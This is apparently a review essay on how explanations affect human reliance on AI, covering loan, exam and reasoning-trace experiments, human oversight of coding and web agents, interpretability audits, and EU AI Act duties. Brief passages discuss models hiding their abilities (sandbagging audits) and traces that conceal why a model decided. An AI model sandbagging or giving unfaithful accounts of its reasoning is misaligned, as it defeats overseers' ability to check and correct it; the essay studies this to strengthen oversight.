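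Feedback at work is often late or missing. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A loan officer could refuse good customers on an AI's advice for a whole career without seeing a single mistake. In hospitals, a later test or operation can sometimes show whether a diagnosis was right, but the doctor who made it learns this only if someone passes the result back.

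## Do the studies measure the same thing?

To test whether an explanation works, researchers may measure people's trust in the AI, their understanding of it, how often they agree with it, or how many of their decisions are right. These measures often move in different directions, so two teams could test the same explanation on the same people and reach opposite conclusions. Researchers also use at least three definitions of "appropriate reliance".

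### One experiment with several answers

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people use explanations better when they can ask for them in a conversation ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). In the study, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. For each one, they decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also see five kinds of explanation, such as the features that mattered most or the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Depending on the group, they used a dashboard, one of two scripted chat assistants, or an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-4.

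The table gives percentages for four of the five groups. The second scripted assistant gave similar results to the first. He et al. report the first two columns, and the last two can be calculated from those because each loan has only two possible answers.

| What people saw | Correct decisions | Agreed with the AI | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62 | 74 | 76 | 70 |
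| Dashboard | 65 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| Scripted assistant | 67 | 89 | 90 | 87 |
| Language model assistant | 63 | 89 | 87 | 93 |

A team that measured agreement would report a large effect, while a team that measured accuracy would report no significant effect (*p* = .059). But the language model assistant would seriously harm a bank that relies on its staff to catch the AI's errors, because people using it accepted about 93% of the wrong recommendations, up from 70% with the advice alone. This harm doesn't show up in overall accuracy because people also accepted more of the right recommendations, which were more than twice as common as the wrong ones.

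In the questionnaires, people with the dashboard or a scripted assistant rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice did. Their ratings of its reliability and their overall trust in it were not significantly different. He and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that conversation gives people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard does, although their abstract says that it does. The one objective test checked whether people could identify the features that most influenced the AI's advice. The group with the language model assistant did significantly worse on it than the other groups with explanations.

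### Trust and preference

People who trust an AI more tend to follow its advice more, but the link is fairly loose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust scores and how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If distrust prompts people to check, a developer who raises trust scores might end up with users who catch fewer errors.

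Asking people which explanation they prefer can also mislead designers. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment on the fat content of meals that appears in the first meta-analysis above. The explanations either showed four similar meals as examples or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. People preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw the examples.

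Buçinca and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it. A high trust score can therefore be a sign that an explanation has failed.

### Predicting the AI and making good decisions

Many studies of explanations give people a proxy task, an easier substitute, instead of a real decision. The most common one is predicting what the AI will say. The idea is that someone who can predict an AI understands it, and that someone who understands it will use it well.

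Buçinca and colleagues tested the second half of this idea by running the meal experiment in both forms. In the proxy version, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content along with the AI's explanation, and predicted whether the AI would say the meal was above a threshold. They trusted and preferred the examples, whereas people who judged the meals themselves favoured the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it when making a real decision. They suspect that even asking people to think aloud makes them try harder than they normally would. The study used one task and a simulated AI, but it is a good reason not to treat success on a proxy task as evidence of better decisions.

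*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prediction task to examine another common shortcut. Developers often use a computer to score how closely explanations reflect what the model used, and assume that a higher score means people will understand the model better. The study showed 200 people charts of wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted the stretch the AI had supposedly used, and for different groups it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right area. After 20 practice charts with feedback, people predicted the AI's answer on 20 more.

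| Share of the right area highlighted | AI's answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. People did clearly worse with explanations that scored 70% than with ones that scored 100%, but lowering the score from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Improving an explanation's score from 55% to 70% would therefore have done almost nothing for users like these.

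People's sense of understanding fell much less than their performance. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At the two lowest levels, where people predicted barely better than chance, 40% and 37% still agreed. People who predicted well also couldn't always describe the rule. In the group with correct heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, but only 12 of them could name the pattern the AI used. The other 11 might have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

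Baer and colleagues had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell whether a poor heatmap was better or worse than none. Their participants also had no background knowledge, unlike a doctor who sees a heatmap highlight an unlikely part of a scan. Nobody had to decide whether to follow the AI, so the experiment can't show whether more correct explanations lead to better decisions.

### Formulas for reliance

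Measuring decisions directly avoids these problems, but researchers still have to choose what to count. The simplest measures use only the AI's advice and the person's final decision:

*over-reliance* = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

*under-reliance* = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

In the ten invented loan cases near the start, the participant accepted two of the three wrong recommendations and rejected two of the seven right ones. Over-reliance was therefore 2/3 and under-reliance was 2/7. Both numbers are necessary because a person who rejects every recommendation has zero over-reliance but gets no benefit from the AI.

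These formulas treat a person who agrees with the AI as relying on it, although they might have reached the same answer alone. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a separate paper from the meta-analysis, therefore proposed two measures that count only cases where the person's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, or the reverse.

*relative AI reliance* = cases where the person switched to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

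*relative self-reliance* = cases where the person kept the right answer / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Suppose the participant in the loan example had answered each case before seeing the advice, and had been wrong on cases 3, 4, 6 and 7. The AI was right on cases 3, 4 and 7, and the participant switched only on case 3, so relative AI reliance is 1/3. On cases 9 and 10, the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. They kept their answer on case 9 but switched on case 10, so relative self-reliance is 1/2. Case 6 counts towards over-reliance but not towards relative self-reliance, because the participant would have made that mistake without the AI.

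The first answers also show that the advice corrected one mistake and caused another. Accuracy does not reflect this, because the participant was right on six cases both before and after the advice.

Explanations often raise one of these measures and lower the other. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, relative AI reliance rose from 0.35 with the advice alone to 0.60 with the scripted assistant, while relative self-reliance fell from 0.57 to 0.23. Relative self-reliance was 0.11 with the language model assistant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. People who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation.

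Each measure uses only some of a person's decisions, so it can rest on very little data. Participants in the loan experiment saw only three wrong recommendations each. If someone's first answer was also wrong on two of those, their relative self-reliance depended on a single decision. The measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake at first. An explanation that exposed the shared mistake would not improve the scores, although a second reader of a scan should hope for that kind of explanation.

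### Answering before seeing the advice

Schemmer and colleagues' measures require people to answer once before they see the AI's advice, because researchers can't tell from a final decision alone whether the AI changed someone's mind. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected this first answer, but asking for it may change how people use the advice.

People who have already worked through a case can compare their own reasons with the AI's and will notice when the two disagree. According to Buçinca and colleagues, Green and Chen found that people with AI advice performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision first. In the skin experiments described earlier, wrong advice also did more harm when people saw it before deciding. The methods that Raees and Papangelis list as improving reliance include "cognitive forcing", which means techniques, such as deciding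 first, that make people think before they accept advice. The standard way of measuring over-reliance also has people decide before they see the advice, so it may reduce the over-reliance it is meant to measure.

Giving a first answer could also make people stubborn, since changing it means admitting a mistake, and this would increase under-reliance. In either case, the results may not carry over to a workplace where employees see the AI's recommendation as soon as they open a file. Over-reliance there could well be worse than in most experiments. Researchers can check by randomly assigning some participants to see the advice immediately, then comparing over-reliance and accuracy between the two groups, since neither measure needs a first answer.

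### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in their 22 studies. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, which is based only on whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on a person was beneficial or detrimental. The table shows how the three definitions classify four of the eight possible combinations.

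| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

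In the first row, good advice leads a person to correct a mistake. This counts as a success under two of the definitions and as a beneficial kind of over-reliance under the third. Anyone who compares "over-reliance" across papers without checking how each one defines it could count the same behaviour as a success in one and a failure in another.

The traditional view can also make an explanation look more helpful than it is. In the used-car experiment, written explanations increased appropriate reliance by this definition, as Mishra and colleagues had predicted. But the researchers warn against taking the result as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

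Raees and Papangelis also coded the studies' reported effects on appropriate reliance, and found positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. These counts cover changes of every kind, including harder tasks and second opinions, so they don't summarize the conflict over explanations specifically. Their summary lists examples and feature-based explanations under "no effect", and explanations that reason from general rules under "positive". Like the earlier count of studies on trust, these counts ignore the size of each effect. Because the studies used three definitions, some of the 18 codes might change if they had all used the same one.

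### Persuasive or informative?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations from large language models (LLMs) on people who could not easily check the answers. The participants were high school graduates. Each saw eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of which were correct. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

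Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report precision and recall, two measures that are standard in machine learning. Recall here is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were right, these two numbers also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

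*wrong answers accepted* = *recall* × (1 − *precision*) / *precision*

Without an explanation, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so people accepted 60.9 × 0.467/0.533 = 53.4% of the wrong answers. The table gives the percentages for all five groups. The gap is the difference between the first two columns, in percentage points.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
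|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61 | 53 | 8 |
| Reasoning trace | 76 | 55 | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 65 | 52 | 13 |
| One-sided explanation | 75 | 58 | 17 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68 | 47 | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. Both do seem persuasive, since people who saw them accepted more answers overall, including more than half of the wrong ones. But the traces also look informative. With traces, the gap between how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones grew from 8 points to 21. It grew as much with two-sided explanations, which Palod and colleagues praise for helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. People judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time with either traces or two-sided explanations, compared with 53.8% when they saw only the answer.

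Both readings are defensible because an explanation can make people more willing to accept any answer and also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Which effect matters more depends on the use. A student checking homework may lose about as much by rejecting a right answer as by accepting a wrong one, and so would do equally well with either explanation. An engineer checking the load on a bridge should prefer the two-sided explanation, because people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers.

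One of the paper's central claims does not match its results. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and they write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with no explanation. But in their results, it fell from 47.3% without an explanation to 41.9% with a trace and 43.9% with a one-sided explanation. People accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with a trace and 54.2% without one, so the trace did not make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. The paper reports these acceptance rates directly, and they differ slightly from the ones derived above.

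Their statistical tests compare every other group only with the two-sided explanation, so none tests whether a trace or a one-sided explanation differs from no explanation. A rough calculation from the printed rates, treating every judgement as independent, suggests that chance could explain both the traces' persuasive effect (*p* ≈ .14) and their informative effect (*p* ≈ .13).

The evidence for two-sided explanations is also weaker than it first appears. In Palod and colleagues' regressions, people with two-sided explanations were more accurate than people who saw only the answer (*p* = .032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations (*p* = .017). But their simpler comparisons of the same groups give intervals that include zero. The accuracy benefit was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

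Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, from the question and the answer alone, so they contained no record of how DeepSeek R1 had reached the answer. People also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw these explanations.

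### When does an explanation do more good than harm?

The earlier formula for the change in accuracy counts every mistake equally. A more general rule allows some mistakes to cost more than others. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. Let *g* be the gain in how often people accept its right advice, and *h* the rise in how often they accept its wrong advice, both compared with AI-only support. If accepting one more right recommendation is worth *B*, and accepting one more wrong one costs *C*, the explanation does more good than harm when

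(1 − *e*) × *g* × *B* > *e* × *h* × *C*

The left side is the average benefit per decision, and the right side is the average harm. When *h* is positive, rearranging gives the break-even ratio of cost to benefit:

*C*/*B* = (1 − *e*) × *g* / (*e* × *h*)

If a wrong acceptance costs more than this many times what a right one is worth, people are better off without the explanation.

For the one-sided explanation, *g* is about 14 points and *h* about 5. At the study's error rate of 50%, the break-even ratio is about 2.8. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time and people reacted the same way, the ratio would be about 25. The table applies the rule to three other comparisons from this and earlier sections.

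| Explanation | Gain in accepting right advice (points) | Rise in accepting wrong advice (points) | Break-even at 50% errors | Break-even at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, for exam problems | 14.1 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Written, for used cars | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 18 |
| Written, for moles (lay people) | 4.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Language model assistant, for loans | 11.4 | 23.3 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

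The same explanation can therefore help in one job and do harm in another. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the explanations for exam problems and used cars would still do more good than harm, but those for moles and loans would do more harm than good. When a lay person wrongly accepts that a melanoma is harmless, the harm could be far more than ten times the benefit of accepting a right answer.

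These ratios are much less certain than they look, mainly because the experiments give poor estimates of *h*. In the study by Palod and colleagues, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 5-point rise could easily be 14 points too high or too low. If the true rise were 19 points, the break-even ratio at a 50% error rate would fall to about 0.7. If explanations did not make people accept more wrong answers, there would be no harm to weigh against the benefit. The paper also contains two slightly different sets of figures, and the directly printed rates give ratios of about 3.6 and 32 instead of 2.8 and 25.

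The ratios for a 10% error rate also depend on people responding to a better AI just as they did to the one in the experiment. But people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them, so *h* could rise as the AI improves and cancel part of the benefit. Finding out requires measuring *g* and *h* at an error rate close to the real one, which takes many more cases per person than most experiments use.

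The rule also leaves out the time people spend on explanations. In the loan experiment, people with the language model assistant took 62 minutes on average to finish, compared with 22 minutes for those who saw only the advice. An employer would have to subtract the cost of that time from the left side.

Finally, the gains and losses in the rule may fall on different people. A bank gains when its staff accept sound advice more quickly, but much of the harm falls on the applicant when staff accept wrong advice to refuse an application. If the bank counts only its own losses, it may judge an explanation worthwhile even when the explanation does more harm than good to the bank and its applicants combined.

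## Do explanations help people check language models and audit them for safety?

Safety work relies on transparency at several points. Users read a language model's reasoning to decide whether its answer is right. Staff review the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code or booking tickets. Auditors look for faults that don't show in a model's ordinary answers. About a thousand people have taken part in experiments on reading a model's reasoning, but only a few dozen in the experiments on agents described below, and hardly any in tests of auditing tools.

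### Finding errors in a reasoning trace

Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The researchers used only arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. To test error detection, they showed each person one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without.

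| Format | Planted errors noticed | Errors located | False alarms on correct traces | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several traces with a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
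| General template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The "located" column includes only people who pointed to a particular step. The "noticed" and "false alarms" columns also include people who answered "I cannot determine". Five people saw no difference between the formats.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and smaller problems, but that plain traces are better for detecting and locating errors. The table supports only part of this. People noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every format, and very slightly fewer with plain traces than with the others. Plain traces were much better than plans for locating an error (21 of 22 against 12 of 21), and a rough calculation suggests that chance would seldom produce a gap that large (*p* ≈ .004). But people did almost as well with a series of smaller problems, which is a highly structured format, so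 simplicity may not be the reason. The differences in false alarms could easily be due to chance, and plans beat plain traces by only 13 votes to 11.

The high detection rates probably overstate how much the traces help people find errors. Everyone saw the same problem six times, so they could notice an error by comparing the versions. The traces were also short, at about four steps on average, and people knew from the questions that there might be an error.

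Park and colleagues avoided the problem of repeated exposure by showing each of their 800 participants a single trace, which explained an AI's moral judgement about a picture and a short description. Participants reported an error in 69% of the traces with a planted contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound traces, so the true detection rate for missing steps may be lower than 39%.

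A missing step is hard to notice because every sentence on the screen may be true. This is a serious problem in practice because missing steps were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in ordinary reasoning from six AI models. When the researchers asked AI models to look for the planted errors, the models had the same trouble noticing missing steps as people did. A company that uses a second AI to check the first may therefore miss the same faults as its staff.

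As noted earlier, confident wording discourages people from reporting errors. If 66% of readers would report an error when the wording is neutral, about 54% would report it when the wording is confident. However, this estimate also draws on reports about sound traces, so confident wording may make people less willing to object to anything, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

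Both experiments tested whether people could find a fault in the reasoning. Palod and colleagues instead used exam problems to test whether reading the reasoning helped people judge the answer.

Real traces can be far longer than four steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation for which the model's trace ran to 97 steps. Their tool, ReasonDiag, checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. It marks suspect steps in red and shows which later steps depend on them. Sixteen people tried it and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Chen and colleagues say it works better than reading plain text, but their study had no comparison group that read plain text, so the claim rests on users' opinions.

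ReasonDiag's automatic checks caught about 80% of the wrong steps in a set of 13 traces, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong, so a user would have to dismiss more than two false alarms for every real error it caught. Asking GPT-5 directly whether each step was wrong caught fewer of the errors (66%), but a larger share of the steps it flagged were wrong (43%). Chen and colleagues argue that a missed error is worse than a false alarm, which is reasonable as long as users keep checking. Someone who has dismissed twenty false alarms may not look closely at the next flag, and 50-minute sessions are too short to show whether that happens.

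### Does the trace show why the model gave its answer?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether the explanation makes sense to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them achieve their goals. A trace can be plausible and useful without being faithful.

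Suppose a model that screens job applications gives lower scores to people with foreign names, but its traces mention only experience and qualifications. A recruiter could check every statement in a trace against the application, find them all correct, and never learn that the name affected the score. To discover this, someone would have to change only the name and see whether the score changed.

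Now suppose the trace lists an applicant as having two years of experience when the form shows twelve. The recruiter can catch this mistake and correct the decision, even if the misreading had nothing to do with the model's score. So an unfaithful trace can still help people catch mistakes in the text, but they can't reliably use it to learn why the model behaved as it did or whether it will do so again.

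*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning traces are unsuitable as explanations. Models write them mainly because the extra working improves their answers, and researchers dispute whether the steps match what produced the output. Many products show only a summary of the trace, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a brief label such as "analysing", so users may never see an error in the full trace.

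Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. This goes too far for someone checking an answer, because a valid proof is useful however the model arrived at it, as Fok and Weld point out. Their argument is much stronger for an investigator who wants to know why a model gave dangerous advice, because a plausible but unfaithful trace could lead the investigator to stop too early. Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, so we don't know how often people make that mistake.

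### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent may take dozens of actions before a person looks at the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who said their oversight relied on spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well such oversight works. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, and a coding agent wrote the first version of the code. The code was correct on two tasks, failed the automatic checks on two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect on the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it and question the agent.

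People readily recognised the faulty code when the checks failed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five, so their confidence gave little warning. Time was a better sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of that gap may be time spent fixing the defect.

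Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that reviewers need to know the subject, and that experience with AI agents doesn't make up for a lack of that knowledge.

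People also fixed more hidden defects in the second half of the session (51%) than in the first (28%). By then they had seen the results of their first three tasks, so feedback may have helped, but so may practice. Their confidence hardly changed, so they did not get better at judging their own work.

Another result relates to the worry that people stop looking for errors when they rarely see any. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this held generally, one correct task would be enough to undo the warning effect of a visible failure. But the 1 in 11 figure comes from six people, and the overall detection rate was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%), so the result justifies little more than running a larger experiment.

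Dissanayake and colleagues' results concern oversight in general, because their study did not vary what the agent told people about its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) varied that information. The paper's agent browses the web and records its actions in text and screenshots. In an early study, 12 employees of a technology company used it on everyday tasks, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants working with the agent got the aquarium task wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

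Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each to the relevant evidence, and marked the requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve other employees each judged eight finished tasks, half with the old display and half with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
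|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Seconds taken when catching an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports the figures in the last two rows, and the counts in the other rows follow from its averages. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more right answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers as before. They did so somewhat faster, but were more confident about the ones they missed.

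One likely reason for the extra confidence is that the marks followed the agent's reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent was wrong to count it as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest these ticks may have contributed to false confidence. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in catching errors. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which would hide the effect of either display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so people in a busy office might catch fewer than 13 in 24.

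### Looking inside a model

Auditors need to find faults that a model's answers may not reveal, such as a bias that appears only in unusual cases. Some of their tools examine the model's internal activity. One of these, the sparse autoencoder, is a smaller program that breaks this activity into features. Ideally each feature responds to something a person can recognise, such as insults or legal language.

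Explanations are better suited to audits than to loan decisions, because an auditor wants to learn about the model rather than the borrower. Guo and colleagues' proof, described earlier, shows that an explanation calculated from the case and the prediction can't tell an ideal reasoner anything new about the borrower. But internal features are evidence about the model that an auditor can't get from a single input and output, so they could help even an auditor who reasons perfectly.

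Guo and colleagues tested this on two models, one trained on a set of online comments that included toxic ones and the other on a set without them. The judge saw a comment and one to five of the most important features inside the model, then had to say whether the model had learned from toxic comments.

Three of the features held about 96% of the information about the answer that an ideal reasoner could have used, and adding more features barely changed that amount. The judge used very little of this information. The judge's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 2 percentage points with three and 4 points with five.

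However, the "human" judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which Guo and colleagues asked to simulate a person's decisions. The gain of 4 points is therefore not evidence about human auditors. A person might do better because they recognise at once what a feature about insults means, or worse because they lose track of five features over hundreds of comments. The result does show that a tool can extract the right information and still be of little use to its reader.

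According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers often measure an interpretability tool by how much it helps an AI agent uncover a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model. The paper adds that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. Testing the tools on AI agents makes sense if agents do the auditing, but a developer or regulator still has to decide whether to believe the agent's report. That person is judging AI advice that comes with an explanation, and tests on agents can't show how well people do this.

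Few published tests of these tools seem to involve people. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report on a team of three or four people who tried to judge whether models were hiding their abilities. With tools for examining model internals, the team was right in one case out of five, and in two out of five once it could also train the models. The study had only one team and no comparison team without the tools, so it can't show how much the tools helped. *DECODE* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing failures in automated interpretation, reports case studies with three domain experts.

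*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design, goals and test conditions make it difficult to say how effective sparse autoencoders are. A regulator who required auditors to use such tools would have almost no evidence that they help auditors find more faults.

### Which lessons carry over from older studies?

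Both the older studies of loans, reviews and scans and the newer evidence give good reason to distrust confidence and preference as measures of success. The new display for the web agent raised confidence much more than accuracy, as did Cohen and colleagues' explanations of visual puzzles. A developer who chooses a trace by asking users whether they like it could end up with one that hides errors.

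Fok and Weld's idea that people need a way to check the answer also seems to apply to coding agents. A failed test reveals a mistake in a program as clearly as a route that crosses a wall reveals one in a maze. People dealt well with visible failures like these but badly with hidden defects. Better automatic tests might therefore help people oversee coding agents more than longer descriptions of what the agent did, although no experiment here compared the two.

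The size of the benefit in Haag's average, 0.09, does not carry over to people reviewing agents, because it comes mostly from short classification tasks and includes no reasoning traces. Someone reviewing an agent can question it, run the result or repair part of it, so a good explanation can help in more ways. But there is also more to read, and a bad explanation can waste more of the reviewer's time. Neither of the agent experiments compared people who saw a record of the agent's steps with people who saw only the result, so neither provides a figure to use instead of Haag's.

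The usual measures of reliance also fit agents poorly, because they require a correct answer that researchers fix in advance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people changed their idea of a correct result as the agent worked, and one person noticed an error but decided it was acceptable. Researchers could count that decision as over-reliance or as a sensible choice.

Audits differ even more from the older experiments. A participant can judge 30 loans in an hour, but auditing one model may take several days. Estimating a team's success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 verdicts, so a study of auditors as precise as an ordinary study of loan decisions would be very expensive. Researchers also have to plant faults in the models to know the right answers, and a team that finds planted faults may still miss unplanted ones.

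## What do explanation requirements ask for, and what do they assume?

An explanation requirement can help a professional judge an AI's advice, let an affected person contest a decision, or let an authority inspect a system. Most of the experiments described so far concern the professional. European law covers all three purposes, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties most relevant to those experiments.

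### Information for the people who use a system

Most of the requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, law enforcement or credit scoring (Annex III), or because it is part of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a medical device (Annex I). The Act also distinguishes the provider, which builds a system, from the deployer, which uses it professionally.

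Article 13, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and "use it appropriately". The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A credit model that produces only a score could therefore comply if the bank knows enough to interpret the score. According to Recital 72, part of the Act's preamble, deployers should be able to understand how a system works and evaluate it. Explaining individual outputs is one way to meet Article 13's duty of transparency.

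Article 14 concerns the individuals who oversee the system. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on AI output
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system.

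The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That makes over-reliance a better measure of success than average accuracy. However, the Act only requires that staff be able to remain aware of over-reliance, and doesn't limit how much wrong advice they may accept.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The experiments on time pressure and pay support this concern. A provider that sells software to a hospital does not decide how many scans each radiologist must read in a day. It can identify oversight measures for the hospital, as the deployer, to carry out, but the radiologists' workload may leave no time for them.

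For one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces, the Act requires a check instead of relying on awareness. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt where the rule is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Explanations for the person affected

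Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when a decision is based on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank that rejected a loan application might explain that its model gave the application a low score, that a loan officer followed the score, and that the main elements were the applicant's income and a missed payment.

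The right has large gaps. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure, which the law firm Steptoe describes as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, so a doctor's use of an AI medical device does not by itself give the patient this right. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

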